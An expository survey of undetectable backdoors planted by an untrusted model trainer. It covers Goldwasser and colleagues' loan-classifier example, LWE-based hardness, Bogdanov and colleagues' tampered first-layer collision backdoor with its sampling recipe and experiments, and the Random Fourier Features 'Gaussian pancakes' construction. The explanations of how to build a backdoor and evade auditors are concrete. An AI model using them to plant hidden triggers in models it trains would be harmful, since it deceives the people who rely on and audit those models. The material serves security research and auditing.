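# Backdoor adversaries who control a model's training or parameters

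## What a backdoor is and where an adversary can reach a model

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a hidden property that gives the holder of a secret some power over the model's outputs or its data that others lack. The word comes from ordinary software, where it means an unobtrusive piece of code that lets someone with a key bypass the usual controls. A backdoor in a model may involve no such code, because a trained model is mostly numbers called weights. A training procedure adjusts these weights until the outputs fit a set of examples, and nobody can read them the way a programmer reads source code. Whoever trains the model can therefore do things to it that the recipient may be unable to check.

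Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* gives lack of expertise and lack of computing power as separate reasons an organisation might outsource its training. For years researchers studied the resulting risk by trial and error. One group would publish an attack and another would publish a defence that caught it, but neither could prove anything about the next attempt. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) applied definitions and proofs from cryptography to the problem, and most of the vocabulary below comes from that paper.

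### The bank and its loan classifier

Their running example is a bank that hires an outside provider, "Snoogle", to train a loan classifier. The classifier takes a customer's name, age, income and address and the amount requested, and returns approve or deny. The bank holds back some of its data and checks the finished classifier against it. This is a good test of accuracy, and Snoogle would find it hard to cheat. But spot checks on typical applications reveal very little about rare ones. Snoogle could build the classifier so that a tiny change to any application, such as requesting 20,013 instead of 20,000, produces an approval, and then sell applicants a "profile-cleaning" service that tells them what to change.

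Formally, a backdoor of this type is a pair of algorithms. The first, Backdoor, takes the place of the agreed training procedure and returns a classifier $\tilde h$ together with a backdoor key, the secret that lets its holder use the backdoor. The second, Activate, takes any application $x$ and the key and returns a new application $x'$ such that

$$\|x - x'\| \le \gamma \quad\text{and}\quad \tilde h(x') = -\tilde h(x),$$

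where $+1$ stands for approve, $-1$ for deny, and $\gamma$ limits how far the application may move. For models that return a number instead of a yes or no, Goldwasser and colleagues let the key holder pick which extreme the output should go to.

The altered application is a trigger, an input or a change to an input that activates the backdoor. A backdoor often has a trigger rule, a function that decides whether an input is a trigger. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, writes this rule as $V(x) \in \{0,1\}$ and calls it the verifier. The bank's defense depends on how many inputs satisfy the rule. If the only trigger is the amount 20,013, the bank can simply refuse that amount. But if new applications can satisfy the rule in endlessly many ways, Snoogle can replace each trigger the bank blocks, and the bank has to recover the rule itself.

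### Small changes, large changes

Even honestly trained models misbehave on inputs chosen to make them do so. Researchers call these inputs adversarial examples. The familiar ones are sensitivity-based, meaning that a small change to the input causes a large change in the output. Snoogle's trick with the last digits is a sensitivity-based example.

The opposite failure is less well known. In an invariance-based adversarial example the input changes a lot and the output hardly moves. The literature uses the term in two senses, which are easy to mix up. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, mean a change, preferably a minimal one, that alters an input's true label while the model's prediction stays put. For the bank, that would be an edit after which any human loan officer would decide differently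 and the classifier does not. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, drop the loan officer. For them a pair of distinct inputs $x, x'$ is $\delta$-colliding for a model $M$ when

$$\|M(x') - M(x)\| \le \delta,$$

and true labels play no part. These are the colliding inputs that matter for the rest of the subject: two different inputs that the model maps to unusually close outputs. Suppose the bank compares new applications with known frauds by measuring the distance between the model's outputs. An engineered collision could then make an innocent application match a fraudulent one.

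A defence against one kind of adversarial example may not protect against the other. Tramèr and colleagues found that defences against sensitivity-based attacks made models more vulnerable to what they call invariance-based attacks.

A backdoor differs from an adversarial example that anybody might stumble on because it has a key, and the key is of little use if outsiders can do just as well without it. Bogdanov and colleagues therefore measure backdoor strength. For collisions, this is the smallest output distance that an efficient outsider can reach, divided by the largest distance that the key holder ever has to accept. The key gives an advantage only if the strength is above 1. For example, if the outsider's best pair is 0.1 apart and the key always gives pairs within 0.001, the strength is 100.

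### What the bank can look at

Whether a backdoor is detectable depends on what the bank compares the classifier with. Goldwasser and colleagues define detectability by comparison with the honest model, which the agreed training procedure would have produced without tampering. Training uses random numbers, so the same procedure can produce many honest models. The bank has to determine whether its model came from the distribution of honest models or from the distribution that Backdoor produces.

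How well a bank can detect a backdoor depends on its access to the model. A bank that only measures average error on held-out data learns very little. A bank that can send the classifier any application it likes and see the outputs can run a black-box test. A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient test of this kind can distinguish the model from an honestly trained one. A white-box test can also use the model's complete description, including every weight, and a backdoor is white-box undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish the two models even with that information. Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) point out in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* that white-box undetectability is strictly harder for an adversary to achieve, because a white-box auditor can also run every black-box check.

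Quanta Magazine matches the two kinds of test to the two reasons for outsourcing. A company with no experts hands over its data, accepts whatever kind of model comes back and tries it out, which amounts to a black-box test. One that has the experts but not the computers can specify the architecture and the training procedure and then go through the weights. (Elsewhere in computer security "black-box" and "white-box" usually describe what the attacker can see. Here they describe the detector.)

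At every level of access, if honest training gives an accurate classifier, the backdoored classifier must be accurate too, because lower accuracy would reveal the backdoor. Triggers must therefore be very rare among ordinary applications.

### How close is close enough

"Cannot tell apart" still needs a number. Total variation distance, the largest advantage that any test can have in telling two distributions apart, supplies one. It runs from 0 to 1, and for distributions $P$ and $Q$ over a finite set of outcomes it is

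$$d_{\text{TV}}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x |P(x) - Q(x)|.$$

Suppose a toy model has a single weight that can be $-1$, $0$ or $1$. Honest training gives these values with probabilities 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25, and Snoogle's version gives them with probabilities 0.22, 0.56 and 0.22. The distance between the two distributions is half of $0.03 + 0.06 + 0.03$, which is 0.06. The best possible test reports tampering whenever the weight is 0. It does so for 56% of Snoogle's models and 50% of honest ones, so its advantage is 0.06, the same as the distance. If the bank initially considers tampering and honest training equally likely, this test gives it the right answer 53% of the time, only slightly better than the 50% it would get by guessing.

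If the model has 1,000 such weights, each drawn independently, the bank can count the zeros. It expects about 500 in an honest model and about 560 in Snoogle's. The count typically varies by around 16 by chance, so a cut-off at 530 separates the two with an advantage above 0.9. Biases too small to notice in one weight add up across many, so a distance is meaningful here only if it covers the description of the whole model.

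A backdoor is statistically undetectable if this distance is small, because then no test, however long it runs, can exceed the stated advantage. The guarantee also covers behaviour. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, if the honest model has 99% accuracy and the distance is $\epsilon$, the backdoored model has at least $99\% - \epsilon$ accuracy.

A backdoor is computationally undetectable if, under a hardness assumption, no polynomial-time test can tell backdoored models from clean ones. Polynomial time means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The total variation distance between the two distributions of models may still be large, and a test that separates them perfectly may exist but take too long to run in practice.

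A statistical guarantee is stronger than a computational one in that it covers tests with unlimited running time, but it can be weaker in the size of the advantage it permits. Cryptographers normally require a negligible advantage, one that eventually drops below $1/n^c$ for every constant $c$ as the size parameter $n$ grows. The advantage that Bogdanov and colleagues allow shrinks towards zero but is not negligible, and they give an efficient test that nearly attains it. Papers also use the terms loosely. Collins and colleagues at one point call a backdoored weight matrix "statistically indistinguishable" from a clean one, although their statement of the lemma shows that the guarantee they are implementing is computational.

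### Hardness assumptions and Learning With Errors

A hardness assumption is the claim that no efficient algorithm solves a particular problem. Nobody has proved the assumptions that matter here, but people believe them because many capable attempts to solve the problems have failed. A proof of computational undetectability shows how to turn any efficient test that detects the backdoor into an efficient algorithm for the hard problem, so if the problem is hard, no such test exists. Statistical undetectability needs no hardness assumption, but the key holder's advantage over outsiders usually does, since an outsider with unlimited time could search for the key.

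The problem that comes up most often is Learning With Errors (LWE), which is to find a secret list of whole numbers from linear equations that are each slightly wrong. Suppose the secret is $(s_1, s_2) = (3, 5)$ and all arithmetic wraps around at 17. The true value of $2s_1 + 7s_2$ is 41, which wraps to 7, but the solver is given 8. The true value of $11s_1 + 4s_2$ is 53, which wraps to 2, but the solver is given 1. With exact values, school algebra would recover the secret from these two equations, and it would work for large systems too. With errors, two unknowns are still easy to find by trial and error, but hundreds are not. School algebra also fails when there are many unknowns, because it multiplies equations and adds them together, and the errors grow at each step until they hide the true values.

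Oded Regev introduced the problem in 2005, in a paper since reposted as *On Lattices, Learning with Errors, Random Linear Codes, and Cryptography* (2024). For the simplest version, in which the unknowns are bits, he notes that $n$ unknowns can be found in polynomial time from about $n$ exact equations. With errors, the straightforward method takes time exponential in $n$, and the best algorithm he knew of reduced the exponent only from order $n$ to order $n/\log n$.

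The assumption has better support than a record of failed attempts. Regev showed that an efficient LWE solver would give an efficient quantum algorithm for certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) in the worst case, meaning even for the hardest lattices. In *Classical Hardness of Learning with Errors* (2013), Brakerski, Langlois and colleagues proved a similar result that doesn't need a quantum computer. According to *Near-Optimal Time-Sparsity Trade-Offs for Solving Noisy Linear Equations* (2024), even an algorithm somewhat faster than exponential would be a breakthrough.

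Telling the slightly wrong values apart from purely random numbers is also believed to be hard, and this variant of the task matters more for backdoors than finding the secret. A trainer who is supposed to use random numbers can instead use numbers with a hidden LWE-like pattern, and the pattern's secret then serves as the backdoor key.

### Three questions to ask of any backdoor

Claims about backdoors are hard to compare until you know which installation channel the adversary controls, what power the adversary gains over the model, and what information the detector is allowed to access.

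The installation channel is the route by which the backdoor enters the model. Kaneko lists six ways in which information about the trigger rule can get there. In the bank's case they would look like this:

- Snoogle relabels some of the training applications and lets the normal procedure learn from them.
- It crafts training applications by computation, so that they fit the rule.
- It tampers with the random numbers that training uses.
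- It writes the weights directly.
- It supplies a secret when the model runs, for instance inside the input.
- It has the model consult an outside service that applies the rule.

The list should also include the architecture and the code around the model, which a provider often delivers with the weights. The first two items are forms of poisoning, which means installing a backdoor by altering only the training data.

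What a key lets its holder do varies just as much. It may flip a decision, force an output of the holder's choosing, or produce collisions, and it may work on every input or only a few. Using a backdoor can also reveal its key. If every trigger comes from adding the same secret vector to the application, a customer who compares his file before and after the change learns the vector and can sell triggers in competition with Snoogle. Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor non-replicable if seeing triggers does not help anyone make new ones.

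Detectors can differ in their task as well as their access. The auditor in the definitions above only has to decide whether a model is honest. Kaneko's defender has to reconstruct the trigger rule, given all the weights, every input and prompt the model needs to run, and a set of inputs labeled as triggers or non-triggers. Success at reconstructing the rule does not imply success at the auditor's task, and a proof that one task is impossible does not settle whether the other is possible.

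A "stronger adversary" can mean one with more control of the training process or one with more control of the model's outputs. An adversary can have considerable control of the outputs with little control of training. For one simple type of network, Goldwasser and colleagues describe a trainer who follows the agreed algorithm on the agreed data, tampers only with the random numbers, and can still reverse the model's decision on any application. In another of their constructions, the trainer can also add a hidden signature check to the model. This non-replicable backdoor gives the trainer more control, since it can produce any output on demand, but an auditor who looks inside the model may notice the addition.

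Bogdanov and colleagues consider an adversary who controls only the random numbers that fill the network's first layer. This control gives the adversary, for every input, another input that collides with it. They leave open whether an adversary could have other or stronger forms of control over a model.

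## Colliding inputs from a tampered first layer

Bogdanov and colleagues (ICML 2026) place their collision backdoor entirely in a network's first layer. This layer multiplies a list $x$ of $n$ whole numbers, such as the pixel values of an image, by an $m \times n$ matrix $A$. Since $m$ is smaller than $n$, the result $Ax$ is a shorter list. The rest of the network, $g$, turns that list into the output, so the model computes $M(x) = g(Ax)$. As in the random-feature backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues, the trainer cheats only when drawing random numbers, but here the guarantee also holds against auditors with unlimited computing time.

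### The networks it works on

The proof puts three constraints on the network:

- The first layer is a compressing matrix of independent Gaussian numbers (draws from the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1), and training never changes it.
- Everything after the first layer roughly preserves distances.
- The inputs are whole numbers between $-B$ and $B$ for some fixed bound $B$.

Some machine-learning methods use frozen random layers because a random Gaussian matrix approximately preserves the lengths of a limited set of vectors. This result, the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma, applies provided that nobody chose the vectors after seeing the matrix.

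The whole-number constraint is needed because outsiders could otherwise find collisions without a key. A matrix with more columns than rows sends some nonzero vectors exactly to zero, and basic linear algebra finds them. Adding one of these to $x$ gives a perfect collision. *Adaptive Robustness of Hypergrid Johnson-Lindenstrauss* (Bogdanov, Rosen and colleagues, 2025) explains why the vector's entries must be both whole and bounded. An attacker could shrink the vector to fit if its entries only had to be small, or scale it up until they were whole numbers if there were no bound.

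To preserve distances, $g$ must satisfy

$$\ell\,\|u-v\| \le \|g(u)-g(v)\| \le L\,\|u-v\|$$

for all $u$ and $v$ and some positive numbers $\ell$ and $L$. The ratio $L/\ell$ is the distortion. The upper bound keeps the key holder's collisions close together on their way through $g$, and the lower bound stops $g$ from creating easy collisions of its own. This rules out the popular ReLU activation, which replaces every negative number with zero. The construction uses leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small constant instead. The later weight matrices must stretch all directions by similar amounts, and they can't reduce the number of dimensions.

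### Drawing the secret before the matrix

The trainer starts with the key and builds the matrix around it:

1. Draw a secret $z$ of $n$ entries, each $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability.
2. Draw a Gaussian row $a$ and keep it only if $|a\cdot z| \le \kappa\sqrt n$. Repeat until there are $m$ rows.
3. Use these rows as the first layer and train the rest of the network as agreed.

For an honest row, $a \cdot z$ is typically about $\sqrt n$ in size, so $\kappa$ measures how much smaller the trainer makes it. To use the backdoor on an input $x$, the key holder submits $x' = x + z$. Then $Ax' = Ax + Az$, and because $Az$ is tiny, the network gives almost the same output for $x'$ as for $x$.

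Throwing rows away until one fits would take far too long for a very small $\kappa$. The practical sampler first draws the value $b$ that $a\cdot z$ should have, from the part of the bell curve within the allowed range, and then draws a row with exactly that product. One way to do this is to draw an ordinary Gaussian row $r$ and spread the correction evenly over its entries:

$$a = r - \frac{r\cdot z - b}{n}\,z.$$

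With $n=4$, $z = (1,-1,1,1)$, $b = 0$ and $r = (0.8, -0.6, 1.1, -0.1)$, the product $r\cdot z$ is $2.4$, so the trainer subtracts $0.6z$ and gets $(0.2, 0, 0.5, -0.7)$, whose product with $z$ is zero. The change is obvious with four weights, but with 4,000, $r\cdot z$ is typically about 63 in magnitude, so each weight moves by only about 0.016, while the weights themselves vary by about 1.

### Why the matrix is not quite Gaussian

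The sampler doesn't return exactly the honest distribution, even though it draws Gaussian rows and a random $z$, because some matrices work with more secrets than others. Suppose there were only two possible matrices, equally likely under honest training, and that one sign vector qualified as a secret for the first and three for the second. A trainer who starts from the secret can reach the first matrix in one way and the second in three, so their probabilities become 1/4 and 3/4, respectively. The total variation distance from honest training is then 0.25.

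In general, let $N(A)$ be the number of sign vectors that qualify for the matrix $A$. The sampler produces each $A$ with its honest probability density multiplied by $N(A)$ and rescaled. If every matrix had the same number of solutions, the tampering would leave no statistical trace at all. Bogdanov and colleagues therefore show that $N$ hardly varies, by comparing the average of its square with the square of its average:

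$$d_{\text{TV}} \le \sqrt{\tfrac12 \ln \frac{\mathbb E[N^2]}{\mathbb E[N]^2}} = O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac mn \log\frac nm}\right).$$

The last expression leaves out a term that vanishes quickly as $m$ grows. In the two-matrix example, the averages are 5 and 4, and the bound is 0.33, a little above the true distance of 0.25.

The factor $m/n$ comes from pairs of sign vectors. $\mathbb E[N^2]$ counts pairs $(y, y')$ that both qualify, and if the two events were independent, the ratio of averages would be exactly 1. They are slightly dependent because two random sign vectors usually overlap a little. Their overlap is $\rho = y\cdot y'/n$, and a typical value of $\rho^2$ is $1/n$. Each row raises the chance that both vectors qualify by a factor of at most $1/\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, which is roughly $1+\rho^2/2$, and over $m$ rows this comes to about $1 + m/2n$. Most of the excess over 1 comes from almost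 unrelated pairs, because there are far more of them than nearly identical pairs. The logarithm accounts for the rare pairs with a large overlap.

The argument works only if honest matrices have solutions, which limits how small $\kappa$ can be. There are $2^n$ sign vectors, and each satisfies all $m$ rows with probability roughly $\kappa^m$, so the expected number of solutions drops below 1 once $\kappa$ falls much below $2^{-n/m}$. The trainer therefore sets $\kappa$ at about that value.

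The bound is also nearly the best possible, because a fast test has an advantage on the order of $\sqrt{m/n}$. An auditor can add up the squares of all the weights in the first layer. The expected total is $mn$ for an honest matrix and about $mn - m$ for a tampered one, because every row of the tampered matrix has lost nearly all its variation in the direction of $z$.

Training the later layers doesn't help the auditor. The honest trainer and the dishonest trainer run the same procedure on their own matrices, and no procedure applied to two distributions can increase the distance between them. The bound therefore applies to all the weights of the finished model.

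### Why outsiders cannot do the same

An outsider who receives $A$ has to find a suitable vector after $A$ has been chosen. Many such vectors exist, but efficient algorithms don't seem to find them. Bogdanov and colleagues (2025) compare how much $A$ shrinks a vector with how much it shrinks a typical one. For some vectors this ratio is as small as about $(2B+1)^{-n/m}$, but the best efficient algorithms only reach about $\frac1B\sqrt{m/n}$. For $m=100$, $n=4000$ and $B=1$, ignoring constants, $A$ shrinks some vector $10^{19}$ times more than a typical one, while the algorithms find one that it shrinks about 6 times more. A wider range of inputs helps the outsider, but only by a factor of about $B$.

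The evidence that this gap is real rests on Learning With Errors. Let $A$ be the random matrix, $s$ a secret vector and $e$ a small error, and let $w = s^{\top}A + e$ with everything wrapped around at 1. The solver has to tell $w$ from a list of purely random numbers. If someone could find a small whole-number vector $x$ with $Ax$ close to zero, the solver would multiply $w$ by it and get

$$w\cdot x = s\cdot(Ax) + e\cdot x \pmod 1.$$

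Both terms on the right are small, so the result is close to a whole number. For random $w$, it could be anywhere between 0 and 1. An efficient collision finder would therefore break this version of the problem. The step works only because $x$ has whole-number entries, since multiplying by a fraction would not preserve the wrap-around.

*Symmetric Perceptrons, Number Partitioning and Lattices* (Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion directly from worst-case lattice problems. The proof starts with an arbitrary lattice and adds Gaussian noise wide enough that the noise's position within a lattice cell looks uniformly random. The resulting input looks like a random matrix, so a solver that works only on random matrices would work on it too. The solver's answer translates back into a lattice vector shorter than the starting ones, and repeating this would solve the lattice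 problem for even the hardest lattices.

These results concern honest matrices, but the outsider is attacking a tampered one. The second-moment bound extends the results to tampered matrices, because it implies that an attack that succeeds with probability $p$ on tampered matrices succeeds with probability at least about $p^2$ on honest ones. An attack that works on 10% of tampered matrices would therefore work on at least about 1% of honest ones, which is enough to contradict the hardness assumption. A small total variation distance alone wouldn't guarantee this. At a distance of 0.16, an attack could succeed on 10% of tampered matrices and on no honest ones.

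### How much the key is worth

Write the backdoor strength as $\delta_1/\delta_0$, with $\delta_1$ for the outsiders' limit and $\delta_0$ for the key holder's guarantee. The key holder's collisions are within about $L\sqrt m \cdot 2^{-n/m}$. The proof stops outsiders at about $\ell/\sqrt n$, apart from a factor $m^\varepsilon$ whose exponent can be as small as one likes. Together these give

$$\frac{\delta_1}{\delta_0} = \Omega\!\left(\frac{\ell}{L}\cdot\frac{2^{n/m}}{\sqrt n\; m^{1/2+\varepsilon}}\right).$$

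The backdoor's strength depends mostly on the ratio $n/m$, which measures how strongly the first layer compresses its input. When that layer has a single row, the strength approaches $2^n$, but the proof then needs a stronger hardness assumption.

This example uses a layer with $m=100$ and $n=4000$ and ignores hidden constants and the factor $m^\varepsilon$. Here $2^{n/m}$ is $2^{40}$, or about $1.1\times10^{12}$. Dividing by $\sqrt{4000}\times\sqrt{100}$, about 632, gives a strength of roughly $1.7\times10^9$ divided by the distortion of the later layers. The limit for outsiders is conservative. The proof only rules out their bringing two first-layer outputs within about 0.016 of each other, but the most obvious attempt, changing one input entry by one unit, moves the output by about 10.

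Without the logarithm, the limit on the detection advantage is about $\sqrt{100/4000}$, or 0.16, so an auditor who starts with even odds would judge correctly at most 58% of the time. Including the logarithm raises the limit to about 0.30. The sum-of-squares test has an advantage of only about 0.045, because tampering lowers the expected total from 400,000 to 399,900, while the total varies by about 900 from one honest matrix to the next. The guarantee applies to one model at a time, so an auditor with 400 independently tampered layers from the same supplier could add up their totals and raise the advantage above 0.7.

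Distortion can greatly reduce the strength. Leaky ReLU multiplies negative numbers by 0.01 by default in PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, so in the worst case each activation layer multiplies the distortion by 100. Even if all the weight matrices preserve distances perfectly, four such layers reduce the guaranteed strength from $1.7\times10^9$ to about 17, and a fifth reduces it to below 1. In the theorem, larger inputs compensate for this loss in deep networks. If the first layer has $\sqrt n$ rows and the depth is $n^{1/4}$, the strength still grows exponentially in $\sqrt n$.

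The proof assumes that the weights can be stored to any precision it requires. In this example, each product $a\cdot z$ should be below $10^{-10}$. If the weights were stored as 32-bit numbers, rounding alone would change the product by about $10^{-6}$, leaving the key holder with a product tens of thousands of times larger than intended.

### The clothing-image experiment

Bogdanov and colleagues also built a small working example with Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of 70,000 grayscale images of clothing in ten categories. Each image is 28 by 28 pixels, so $n = 784$, and the frozen first layer has $m=256$ rows. The network produces embeddings, lists of numbers meant to be close together for similar images. During training, a penalty term pushes the later weight matrices towards preserving distances.

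Even with the constraints, a linear classifier that reads the embeddings gets about 89% of the test images right, compared with at most about 84% for purely linear models. Adding $\pm1$ to a fully black or white pixel would take it out of range, and the demonstration adds a scaled-up $z$ to make the change more visible. The researchers therefore shifted pixel values towards gray after training, which lowered accuracy to about 86.5%. They report that colliding pairs can be orders of magnitude closer in the embedding than other images of the same category, depending on the parameters.

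However, the theorem gives no useful guarantee for this layer. The ratio $n/m$ is about 3.06, so $2^{n/m}$ is about 8.4, and dividing by $\sqrt{784}\times\sqrt{256} = 448$ gives 0.019 even before any distortion. The bound on detection is also weak, since $\sqrt{256/784}$ is about 0.57. The researchers leave a precise estimate of the total variation distance for concrete parameters to future work. Vafa and Vaikuntanathan's hardness proof doesn't cover such a layer either, because it requires the number of columns to grow as a large power of the number of rows. They list the case where the two stay in proportion as an open question.

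The case for small layers is therefore empirical. Bogdanov and colleagues planted the all-ones vector in matrices with 100 columns and ran simple algorithms to find competing vectors with entries $-1$, $0$ and $1$. The simplest picks the shortest column. Cool, from the 2025 paper, goes through the columns one by one and adds or subtracts each, whichever keeps the running total shorter. KernelRound, from the same paper, takes a random vector that the matrix sends exactly to zero and replaces each entry with its sign. The table gives the best of 100 runs for Cool and KernelRound, and smaller values are better.

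| Rows $m$ | Planted secret | Shortest column | Cool | KernelRound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $1.6\times10^{-10}$ | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| 20 | $2.6\times10^{-10}$ | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 30 | $3.3\times10^{-10}$ | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.22 |

The values must be scaled lengths, since a column of ten Gaussian numbers is almost never as short as 0.14. Cool did best but still missed the planted value by a factor of 190 million to 390 million. The researchers put the strength at roughly $10^9$.

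These numbers are far better than the theorem's, because the experiment uses a $\kappa$ of about $10^{-9}$, well below the $2^{-n/m}$ that the proof allows. Untampered matrices of this size almost never have such a good solution, so an auditor with unlimited time could detect the tampering by trying all $2^{100}$ sign vectors and finding one such solution. The researchers think it plausible that no efficient test can do this, but they haven't proved it. They ran a standard normality test on each row of the 30-row matrix, and no row looked suspicious. That is weak evidence, because the test examines the spread of the weights in a row and is barely sensitive to a single missing direction.

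A very small $\kappa$ also risks exposing the key. The LLL algorithm, a standard method for finding short lattice vectors, will recover the planted secret if it stands out enough from other candidates. In experiments with up to 50 columns and a fixed ratio $n = \frac{10}{3}m$, LLL failed as long as $\kappa$ was at least $10^{-m/3}$. For larger matrices, the researchers expect rounding errors to defeat LLL at any $\kappa$. But these errors come from ordinary arithmetic, and higher-precision lattice software is widely available, so it would not be safe to assume that a matrix with 100 columns is secure against an attacker who uses such software.

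### What the key holder cannot do

Adding the key $z$ to an input $x$ produces a different input for which the model gives the same output, so someone with the key cannot use it to choose the output. If the bank's model rejects an application, it also rejects the application with $z$ added.

The partner must also be $x + z$, or $x$ plus some other small multiple of $z$, with the output distance growing in proportion to the multiple, so the key holder can't take two existing photographs and make them match. In the bank's fraud check, Snoogle could produce a record that collides with a known fraud, but every entry would differ from the fraudulent record by the same number of units, up or down depending on $z$. The backdoor is also replicable, because anyone who sees both records can work out $z$.

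The theorem doesn't cover an ordinary ten-class classifier. Its last layer is a linear map from perhaps 256 numbers to ten scores, so changes along at least 246 directions don't affect the scores, and the lower bound $\ell$ is zero. The theorem doesn't cover the bank's approve-or-deny classifier for the same reason. The key would still produce collisions in such a network, but the proof no longer shows that outsiders can't find them, and a classifier is supposed to give thousands of different shirts the same answer. This is why the demonstration uses an embedding model.

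### The secret as proof of ownership

The same asymmetry has a benign use in establishing where a model came from, and Bogdanov and colleagues list provenance among their paper's keywords. A company that plants $z$ in its own model can later identify a stolen copy by showing $z$ to a judge, who multiplies the first layer by $z$ and checks that the result is far smaller than an outsider could achieve with any efficient algorithm. Showing $z$ gives away the key, so the company could instead use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic protocol that convinces the judge that the company knows such a $z$ without revealing it.

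A thief could try to spoil this proof by adding noise to the weights, but mild noise isn't enough. In the layer with 100 rows and 4,000 columns, noise a thousandth the size of the weights would ruin the near-perfect collisions, but the matrix would still shrink $z$ about a thousandfold, far more than it shrinks any vector an outsider could find by known methods. The thief would do better to plant a second secret in the stolen copy, using the same small correction to each row that the original trainer used. Both parties could then produce a working key for that copy, and the company would need a dated record of its original first layer to show whose secret came first.

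## Tampering only with the random numbers used in training

The random-number backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues can turn a rejected loan application into an approved one, which the collision key cannot do. It works even if Snoogle has to prove to the bank that it ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data. They give a full construction for networks with cosine features and sketch a weaker version for networks with ReLU features. Both kinds of network have one hidden layer, with random weights that training does not change. The backdoor is guaranteed to be undetectable only to observers with limited computing power.

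### Random Fourier Features

Kernel methods classify an input by its similarity to the training examples. This is slow when there are many examples, so in 2007 Rahimi and Recht proposed a cheaper approximation, Random Fourier Features. It turns an input $x$ with $d$ entries into $m$ random features

$$\phi_i(x) = \cos\big(2\pi(g_i\cdot x + b_i)\big),$$

where $g_i$ is a row of $d$ independent Gaussian numbers and $b_i$ is a random number between 0 and 1. Training leaves the rows alone and only fits the output weights $w_i$ in

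$$h(x) = \text{sgn}\Big(\sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(x)\Big).$$

Each feature is a wave running across the input space in a random direction. Two inputs have nearly the same features if they are very close together and unrelated features if they are far apart.

Snoogle picks a secret vector $s$ as its key and draws the rows so that every product $g_i\cdot s$ is very close to a half-integer, such as $-0.5$, $0.5$ or $3.5$. Adding $s$ to $x$ then shifts each cosine by an odd number of half-periods, which reverses its sign. For example, if $g_i\cdot x + b_i = 0.1$, the feature is $\cos 36° = 0.81$. If $g_i\cdot s = 3.5$, the sum becomes 3.6 and the feature becomes $\cos 216° = -0.81$. Since all $m$ features change sign, so does their weighted sum, whatever weights the training procedure found. Adding $s$ a second time reverses the signs again, so the same key also produces colliding inputs, $x$ and $x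 + 2s$.

The products are not exactly half-integers, and the small errors could change the outcome if the weighted sum were almost zero. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore assume that training keeps the sum some distance from zero on every real input. This margin may shrink as the network grows, but no faster than a fixed power of the network's width. Snoogle can always make the errors smaller than the margin.

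### Gaussian pancakes

The rows must still look Gaussian. To show that they do, Goldwasser and colleagues use Continuous Learning With Errors (Continuous LWE), a version of LWE with real numbers in place of whole ones, which Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang introduced in 2021. A sample is a pair $(y, z)$, where $y$ is a Gaussian vector with $d$ entries and

$$z = \gamma\,(y\cdot u) + e \pmod 1.$$

Here $u$ is a secret unit vector, $e$ is a small Gaussian error, and $\gamma$ is at least $2\sqrt d$. The task is to distinguish such pairs from pairs in which $z$ is purely random.

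Keeping only the samples with $z$ close to $1/2$, and then discarding $z$, leaves vectors $y$ for which $\gamma\,(y\cdot u)$ is close to a half-integer. These vectors can therefore serve as rows with the key $s = \gamma u$. They follow an ordinary Gaussian distribution in every direction perpendicular to $u$, but along $u$ they lie in thin, evenly spaced layers, so researchers call this distribution "Gaussian pancakes". With $d = 10$ and $\gamma = 2\sqrt{10}$, the layers are about 0.16 apart, and about 25 of them fit between $-2$ and $2$.

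The layers follow the outline of the bell curve, so the rows vary along $u$ almost exactly as much as honest rows do. Summing the squared weights therefore gives an auditor practically no advantage here, though it gives a slight one against the collision backdoor. Methods that look for directions with unusual variance fail for the same reason. An auditor who guessed $u$ would see the layers immediately, but there are far too many directions to try.

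The proof of undetectability is a reduction. Given rows of unknown origin, someone could train a classifier on them and run an auditor's backdoor test on it to learn whether the rows were Gaussian or pancakes. Bruna and colleagues showed that an efficient way to tell the two apart would give an efficient quantum algorithm for worst-case lattice problems. According to Collins and colleagues, a later proof starts from ordinary LWE and does not need quantum computers. The reduction still works if the auditor sees the training data and the random numbers that Snoogle claims to have used, because it can supply those too.

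An auditor with unlimited time, however, would hardly ever be wrong. If every product $g_i\cdot s$ is within 0.001 of a half-integer, an honest row would pass this check with probability 0.002, and 1,000 honest rows would practically never all pass. The total variation distance is close to 1, whereas for the collision backdoor it tends to zero.

If Snoogle doesn't want to change every entry of an application, it can hide a smaller pancake problem in randomly chosen coordinates and fill the rest with ordinary Gaussian numbers. For any constant $c$, the key then has $d^{1/c}$ nonzero entries and a length of $2d^{1/2c}$. With $d = 10{,}000$ inputs and $c = 2$, the key changes 100 entries and has length 20. With $c = 4$, it changes 10 entries and has length 6.3, but the hidden lattice problem then has only 10 dimensions. The theorem allows any fixed $c$ because it describes what happens as $d$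 grows without limit, but at practical sizes a very sparse key may be easy to find.

### The ReLU version

The second network uses the features $\max(0, g_i\cdot x)$, averages them and compares the average with a threshold $t$:

$$h(x) = \text{sgn}\Big(\frac1m\sum_i \max(0, g_i\cdot x) - t\Big).$$

Training sets only $t$. Because the inputs have length 1, each $g_i\cdot x$ in an honest network is Gaussian with variance 1, and the average feature is about $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or 0.4.

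Snoogle draws the rows from $N(0, I + \theta\nu\nu^{\top})$ instead of $N(0, I)$, where $\nu$ is a secret unit vector with only $k$ nonzero entries and $\theta$ is between 0 and 1. The rows then have variance $1+\theta$ along $\nu$ and variance 1 in every direction perpendicular to it. To draw such a row, Snoogle can take a row from $N(0, I)$ and add $\sqrt\theta\,q\,\nu$, where $q$ is a fresh draw from $N(0, 1)$.

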